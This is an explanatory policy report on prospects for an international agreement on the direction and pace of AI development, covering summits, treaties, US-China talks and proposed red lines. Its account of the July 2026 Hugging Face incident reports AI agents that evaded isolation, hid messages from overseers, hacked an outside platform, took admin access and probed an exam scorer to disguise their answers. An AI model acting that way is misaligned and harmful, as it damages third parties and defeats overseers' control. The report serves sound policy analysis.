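# Whether the world can agree on the direction and pace of AI development, and what an agreement would have to cover

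## What a consensus on AI would be, and how it differs from a standard or a treaty

A consensus on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a shared position among states and AI companies on which systems to build and how fast to build them. No such consensus existed as of December 2026. Governments have issued declarations and opened talks, and companies have made safety promises, but no international agreement limits how quickly the most capable systems improve.

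Calls for a limit go back at least to March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. In September 2026, leaders of several of the main AI companies revived the idea. According to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, US president Donald Trump indicated that he had no interest in slowing down, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as fearmongering. Singer thinks Beijing may change its position once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

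Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present and says a durable system, if one ever comes, may emerge only after a crisis. That may be right, but how pessimistic to be depends on what counts as agreement. Getting every state to sign a treaty would be much harder than getting two governments and a few companies to do roughly the same thing at the same time.

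### Direction and pace

The direction of AI development means which kinds of AI systems, capabilities and uses people pursue, and which they rule out. Its pace means how fast the most advanced systems become more capable. States could agree on either one without agreeing on the other.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached an agreement in Shenzhen in November 2026 that covers the direction of AI development but not its pace. They agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. Even if both governments kept the promise perfectly, their companies could still train models of any size, because the promise covers only one use of a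 finished model.

States could agree on the pace of AI development without agreeing on its direction. Suppose every state with large data centres capped the computation a developer could use for one training run, and raised the cap by a fixed amount each year. Progress would probably slow, but the cap would not restrict how the resulting models were used. An army could still put one in a weapon, and a police force could still use one to watch a whole population.

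Direction and pace can't be separated when the use in question is AI development itself. A ban on letting AI systems do AI research would be a rule about direction, but it would also slow the rest of AI development.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Because the systems that qualify change over time, an agreement that covers them needs either a fixed level of capability or a rule for updating that level. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. People often measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and it appeals to regulators because much of it consists of large physical objects.

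Recursive self-improvement has a less settled meaning. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a future AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used it more broadly for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he described as already starting across the industry. A ban on recursive self-improvement would restrict what companies were already doing only if it used Amodei's definition. From here on, the term has the wider sense of AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems.

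### Five forms an agreement could take

An agreement on either direction or pace could take several forms, and they differ a lot in how much they demand.

| Form | Who makes it | What it obliges | How quickly it can change | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Experts whom governments or international bodies appoint | Nothing | With each new edition | There is nothing to breach, though a government that ignores the findings may face criticism |
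| Political declaration | Heads of government or ministers | A promise without legal force | Within days, if leaders want | Embarrassment, and less trust in the next promise |
| Technical standard | Specialists from companies, agencies and universities, working through a standards body | Nothing, until a law, a contract or a customer requires compliance | Often about three years for a new standard, with reviews every few years | Loss of a certificate or a customer, or a fine where a law requires compliance |
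| Parallel national policies, on condition of reciprocity | Each government for itself, in view of what the others do | Whatever domestic law demands of companies, and no legal duty between states | As fast as each government can change its own rules | The others drop their restraint as well |
| Binding treaty | States, by signing and ratifying | Legal duties between the parties | Slowly, since amendments usually need fresh ratification | Dispute procedures, sanctions, or withdrawal by the other parties |

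A shared scientific assessment looks like the weakest of these, yet Chatham House treats a common view of the risk as a precondition for any international agreement. That seems too strong for agreements that require little of governments. In September 2026, the US and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits without waiting for a common view. The precondition is more convincing for agreements that require a lot, because a government that has to give up months of progress will want to know which danger it is avoiding and whose evidence supports that.

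That evidence is hard to share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the independent evaluator unusual access but kept the right to remove confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. So data that might persuade a foreign government that AI is moving too fast could also help that country's companies develop it faster.

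Political declarations avoid this difficulty because they commit governments to very little. For the September dialogue, for example, the two governments never had to agree on one text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with a next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with a next exchange "in November 2026". The American wording reflects Trump's dislike of the term AI and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. From here on, this report uses superintelligence in its usual sense of AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Using two names for the subject would risk a legal dispute in a treaty, but it doesn't matter in a declaration because no court will have to interpret it.

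People propose technical standards as a substitute when diplomacy stalls. *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan*, published in late 2025 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, civil society groups and universities, argues that industry standards and regional partnerships may still make headway where states cannot agree. This is sensible for part of the problem. Standards committees are good at settling definitions, and Partnership on AI reported that European organisations had begun to plan for "sovereign AI" and "AI agents" without agreeing on what the terms meant.

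Standards cannot settle whether to build an AI system at all, or how soon. They describe how to do a kind of work well, for organisations that choose to do it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations that want to comply to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and keep records. A company can meet all of these requirements and still train a model ten times larger than its last one, this year or in five years. The specialists who write standards often work for the companies that will apply them, and they have no mandate to decide that a product should not exist.

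Standards and legal limits can be hard to separate in practice. If a test takes four months and a law forbids release before a model passes, the test slows the developer down, but the prohibition comes from the law. Specialists can agree on how to measure a model's ability to do AI research without settling which score should stop a training run. In the European Union, the AI Act similarly creates the legal duties, while a separate General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies guidance on meeting them. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, although Chatham House points out that it is contested and non-binding, and so vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

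Under parallel national policies, each country restrains itself on the condition that the others do too. In 1991 the US and Soviet presidents announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons within about a week of each other, without a treaty. Anthropic has stated a similar condition for itself. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. It sees little value in acting alone, since a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead.

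This form of agreement is attractive because it is fast, but it gives no one authority over the parties. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Governments can write the first two into their own laws. But without an agreed adjudicator, each side decides for itself whether the other has cheated, so an honest mistake can end the arrangement just as a real breach can.

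A binding treaty can provide the adjudicator. It can also come into force without the states that matter, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it and its negotiators choose how many ratifications it needs. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A hundred states without frontier developers could similarly ban the training of very large models, with little effect on the developers who train them. Such a treaty might still do some good by giving other states a text to join later or by stigmatising what it forbids. For now, Chatham House sees no incentive for Washington to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it could regulate at home. It also believes that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (a model's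 trained parameters).

AI's rapid progress is a problem for slower forms of agreement, such as treaties. By Anthropic's figures, the company's best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. Two years would be quick for treaty talks, but diplomats who started in March 2024 would have finished with a very different sort of system in mind. Drafters can partly get around this by putting the treaty's numbers in an annex that the parties can adjust without ratifying the whole treaty again, though they still have to decide in advance which changes count as adjustments.

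### Three meanings of "global consensus"

People may mean any of three things by a consensus on AI, and whether the world can reach one depends heavily on which they mean.

At the United Nations, consensus means in practice that none of the 193 member states objects to a text. A state with no AI industry can delay agreement on the wording as easily as a state with a large one. Chatham House warns that this pushes negotiators towards terms weak enough for every state to accept, a complaint critics have already made about the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The resulting texts signal a willingness to talk, but they can be so mild that every developer already complies.

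Agreement among the states and companies able to build frontier AI involves far fewer parties, chiefly the US, China and firms based there, but each party's compliance matters more. In Leicht and Singer's exchange, Leicht argues that if even one major developer defected, almost as much risk would remain as before. Companies count here as parties in their own right because, outside China's state-directed laboratories, they make most of the important decisions, and governments have limited means of monitoring them. Chatham House cites industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, whereas Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023.

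Consensus can also mean that most of the public, or most experts, hold the same opinion. By mid-September 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Their opinion deserves some weight because they are close to the work, but their signatures don't commit their employers. Shared opinion also achieves little by itself. Much of the industry's leadership leaned toward the signatories' view that month, but neither the US nor the Chinese government acted.

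From here on, consensus means a position that the actors able to change the outcome accept and act on, whether or not it is legally binding. This is closest to agreement among the builders, but it also includes others who could change the outcome, such as a state that controls an essential part of the chip supply. It doesn't require all 193 UN members to agree, and a favourable opinion poll doesn't establish it. The requirement to act on the position is demanding. Trump and Xi plainly accept a position on military AI, but outsiders can't tell whether they are acting on it until their governments explain how they will apply it.

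### Why the question became practical in 2026

For a long time, it was unclear what anyone would do with a slowdown. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals for one made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. He now wants a slowdown because of two developments in 2026.

One was the share of AI research that AI had taken over. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For a cleaner comparison, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from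 about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Models were weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 research sessions in which a human researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models to propose the next step. The best model's proposal beat the human's 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So in the spring of 2026, people still mattered most for choosing the problem and much less for the work that followed.

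METR made an outside estimate of the overall effect in the autumn, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises. After eleven weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, the evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Governments would hardly notice a speed-up at the bottom of that range. But METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, so negotiators have less time than the pace of earlier years would have suggested.

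The other development was a security failure at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of several models on an exam of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It ran the models as agents, working through many steps without supervision. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal system. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

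The independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board and sent 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the exam's answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents reached their answers.

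The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error), isolated models under test more tightly, and called the episode a "warning shot". It also committed to "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risk.

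The damage was small, and the models were running under looser safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt, but he worries about a group of agents with the same disposition and more ability. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and nothing in the July record establishes it. OpenAI more modestly expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities, in which case one company may not be able to fix the problem alone. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling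 AI incidents.

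## What governments have agreed so far

When the US and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, governments had already spent three years producing international texts on AI. Most are political declarations. Several address the direction of AI development, usually by naming uses or outcomes that governments want to avoid. None limits its pace, and the first treaty specifically on AI covers almost none of the training of new models.

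### The summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the final declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said the companies building these models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They also promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies. The declaration didn't oblige any government to do much, but its wording is more direct about frontier AI than most of what governments have endorsed since.

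The Bletchley summit also resulted in the International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025. At the summit, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to test models before release.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to addressing the pace of AI development. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds for severe risk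 and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

Together, the two promises could have limited the pace of AI development, with governments setting thresholds and developers stopping when they reached them. But China sent a delegation to Seoul and did not sign the ministers' statement. The governments that did sign had no common thresholds to adopt when they met again in Paris.

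The French hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 shifted attention to access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. About 60 countries signed the summit's statement, including China and India. The US and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. US vice-president JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Tougher language on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would probably have made the US even less willing.

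At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the US, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. The US could hold that position and still endorse the declaration because its commitments are voluntary.

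The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the commitments on frontier AI became weaker. The change in membership probably explains this better than the organisers' renaming of the event from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit and then an "impact" summit. Most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developers, and access to AI is more pressing for them than limits on it. Such a large group, nearly 90 governments, was unlikely to agree on rules for the few companies that develop frontier AI.

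### A voluntary code and a binding treaty

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, wrote more specific rules for developers. Through the Hiroshima process, which Japan started as chair in 2023, it published a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that build advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, secure the model weights, report publicly on capabilities and limitations, and help users recognise AI-generated content.

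The code also addresses the direction of AI development. It states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. A strict reading could rule out a good deal of frontier development, but each company decides for itself what counts as a substantial risk and breaks no law by ignoring the code.

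Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' own accounts of how they apply the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. This is more checking than the summit declarations provide for, but the OECD does not audit the answers, so readers learn only what companies choose to disclose.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, went further and produced a binding treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The US (then under President Biden), Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. Signing alone doesn't bind a state to the treaty's obligations. The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, including at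 least three from Council of Europe members, and still did not have them a year after opening for signature.

States that ratify the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations or deal with the risks in some other way. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In most cases, therefore, the treaty would not affect a company's training of a much larger model in a country that had ratified it.

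The convention is stronger than the declarations on the direction of AI development. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. But a government that makes this assessment and decides against any ban has complied. Parties must also report their actions periodically to a conference of the other parties, which has no inspectors.

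### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, as it had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Both deal only with non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to compare experience. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Under the founding resolution, the co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to agree on a text.

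When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted in favour, and only the US and Paraguay voted against. US opposition leaves a serious gap, even though the result would count as overwhelming support in most UN business. The panel's main use would be to give governments a common view of the risks, and the government with the most frontier developers on its territory opposed it before it had published anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

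Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons separately, under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

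The Geneva decision matters for the direction of AI development because the text could rule out some weapons entirely. But there is still no draft after 13 years, which is a discouraging precedent for negotiating over pace in the same way.

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have also avoided broader promises on military AI. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but the US and China did not. According to the US, Trump and Xi made each other a fairly similar promise nine months later.

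### From New York to Washington

Earlier US-China talks produced one notable result, a November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The former US officials in Chow's article supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, which may help it keep support in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to be careful about what they share.

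China and the United States then took up AI in their trade negotiations. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI at the September round in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats.

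Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The leaders differed mainly in that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump resisted them because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The visit still ended with the agreement on the incident channel and on a regular Dialogue about risks and benefits. The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News reported no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as one page with few details.

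The two governments also used different names for the technology, which suggests they disagree about what they agreed. The White House said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use it. If they differed in a similar way over what counts as a prohibited training run, each could accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

The US government also set a limit on the Dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported, which suggests that the US sees it as a place to exchange information.

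Neither government has published the details that will determine how useful the incident channel is. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, two months after the New York talks, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

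Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the November US-China AI dialogue from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two governments agree which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one fails to do so. Its central case was models that escape or slip out of control. It also called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a "major risk", arguing that they could not coordinate on anything more complicated until they had.

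The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how this proposal differs from the American one. The attack would clearly qualify under the Chinese commentary's description because it was an escape by AI agents. Under the American proposal, an official would first have to decide that it threatened national security, and might well have decided that it didn't because the damage was small. OpenAI also took several days to notice the attack and trace it to its own agents, and a government can't warn another government about something that its own companies haven't found or reported.

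### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the Dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

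After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and indicated that he would not allow it. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are weak enough, but companies have nothing to follow while the guardrails remain undefined.

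Bessent revealed the military promise a day later on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it from that interview. In the broadest, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the others, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no major operation should begin without a human. The broadest version would forbid a drone that picks and attacks a target by itself. The narrower ones would allow it once a person had approved the wider operation, and perhaps even without that approval, since a single strike is hardly a major operation. The Geneva negotiators have been arguing about weapons of this kind for 13 years.

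The official Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither the guardrails nor the military promise. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists AI last among the subjects Xi raised, after drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud. Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In this account, the two sides agreed only to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to the report, Trump supported closer cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

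Although a readout omits the promise, the leaders quite possibly agreed on the principle in conversation and only one government chose to announce it. Xi's statement about human control is consistent with what Bessent described, and Beijing had accepted a narrower version of the same idea, for nuclear weapons, two years earlier. But the public evidence for the military promise comes from one side, and the wording changed within an interview. Neither government could point to a shared text if a dispute arose.

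Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between these measures and the military promise, which he said had nothing to do with competition. He also argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

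The US chip controls are probably the closest any government has come to a policy on pace, because they are meant to slow frontier AI development in China. The US imposed them without China's consent and offers no restraint of its own in exchange. China's government could reasonably infer that the US cares about how fast AI advances mainly when the AI is Chinese, which would make a later US proposal that both countries limit their pace harder to believe.

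### Whether the Dialogue has met

The answer depends on what counts as a meeting. By the Chinese commerce ministry's count, the first dialogue on AI took place at the September trade talks, before the leaders announced the new arrangement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) accordingly referred to a "next round" in November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting of the new mechanism would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman gave no date and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*

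No outcome from a November round was public by early December. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would advance the Dialogue, so Washington may regard the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. That would satisfy the wording of the September statements, but it would not be the working session on testing methods that Bessent had outlined. No agenda, text or list of participants for the Dialogue has been published so far.

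In the Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next use the Dialogue to discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system, because an incident channel only helps after something has gone wrong. Ministers in Seoul left that question unanswered in 2024. Trump and Xi have another opportunity to discuss it in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, though tariffs are likely to take up much of the time.

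### The instruments compared

"Verification" in the table means any way for parties to check one another's conduct, including reports that they write about themselves.

| Instrument | Parties | Binding? | Direction | Pace | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No | Warns of catastrophic harm from frontier models | Nothing | None |
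| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments; companies apply it voluntarily | No | Discourages systems that pose substantial risks | Nothing | Companies' own reports to the OECD |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | Names dangerous capabilities | A plan to identify risk thresholds, with no duty to stop at them | None |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (opened 2024) | Signatories include the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Yes, for parties that ratify, once in force | Duty to assess whether some uses need a ban | Nothing | Periodic reports to the other parties |
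| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | No | Favours open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Nothing | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (created 2025) | All UN members may take part; the US voted against the panel's membership | No | Evidence and discussion only | Nothing | None |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | Favours wide access and trustworthy AI | Nothing | None |
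| US and China incident channel and Dialogue (September 2026) | US and China | No | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Nothing | None; alerts depend on each side's willingness to send them |
| Shenzhen understandings (November 2026) | US and China, by the American account | No | Human involvement in military decisions; undefined "minimum guardrails" | Nothing | None |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Parties to the 1980 weapons convention | Undecided | Rules on autonomous weapons, still to be drafted | Nothing | Not yet settled |

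## What the agreement would have to say about direction

Most proposals for an agreement on direction list things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. Campaigners and scientists call these limits red lines. A red line may rule out a use (letting AI launch nuclear weapons), a behaviour (an AI system copying itself without permission) or a whole kind of system (superintelligence). Governments write more often about positive aims, such as sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. Aims are easier to agree to, partly because it is hard to show that anyone has failed to honour one.

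### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the number has since passed 300. The signatories include the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. No leading US developer has signed as a company, although employees of several have signed as individuals.

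The Call does not define the lines. Its organisers give examples, from nuclear command to chatbots that pretend to be human, but endorse none of them and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Leaving the lines undefined probably helped to recruit signatories, since people worried about children and people worried about human extinction could sign the same text. But a government that accepted the Call wouldn't know what it had promised to prohibit.

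Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline. The organisers suggested that, by the end of 2026, states could start work on a General Assembly resolution welcoming a set of red lines, or a group of willing states could open treaty negotiations. Either step would only begin the process, and governments had publicly taken neither by early December.

The closest thing to a response came exactly a year after the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would check compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. States would still have to negotiate those thresholds. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not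 sign the call.

In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the Call's deadline. Autonomous weapons are the one example from the Call on which governments have agreed to draft rules, and those rules may not be binding.

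### What Chinese and Western scientists agreed on

A smaller group had already written down specific lines. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. Their founders include Hinton's fellow Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2024 the participants met in Beijing and signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which proposes five:

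- No AI system should be able to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers building a new system that is at least as capable.
- No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
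- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The scientists wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross these lines, so that regulators wouldn't have to prove a system dangerous. The scientists could not bind their governments, and words like "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to argue about. Still, the list shows that researchers from both countries can agree on more than generalities.

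It also shows how quickly technology can overtake a red line. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the group's most recent meeting, in London. The scientists warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models, advice that assumes the capability exists. A few weeks after the declaration, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2024 line on cyberattacks arguably held because the losses were small, but the scientists had defined it by what a system can do, and the agents plainly had much of that ability.

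### Which lines could work

An agreement needs limits that all parties interpret the same way. The parties must also be able to detect a breach before it does harm, and a limit will not last if a major state gains a lot by refusing it. Few candidate limits do well on all three counts.

| Candidate | Can it be defined? | Can others see a breach before harm? | Who gains by refusing? |
|---|---|---|---|
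| No help with biological weapons | Mostly, once parties agree how much help is too much | Often, by testing models before release | Almost no state |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Yes for the launch order, poorly for the advice before it | Rarely, because command systems are secret | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike |
| No mass surveillance | Poorly, since police and intelligence work overlaps with it | Sometimes, from leaks and purchases | Governments that rely on it |
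| No unapproved self-copying | Yes, with some work | Yes, in a sealed test | Few states |
| No system that people cannot shut down | Yes | Yes for a company's own servers, no for published weights | States that promote open-weight models |
| No autonomous cyberattacks | Partly, since defenders use the same skills | Partly | States with large hacking programmes |
| No superintelligence | Poorly | Only through indirect measures | Any state that expects to build it first |
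| No fully automated AI research | Depends on how much people must contribute | Only with access inside companies | States whose developers lead |
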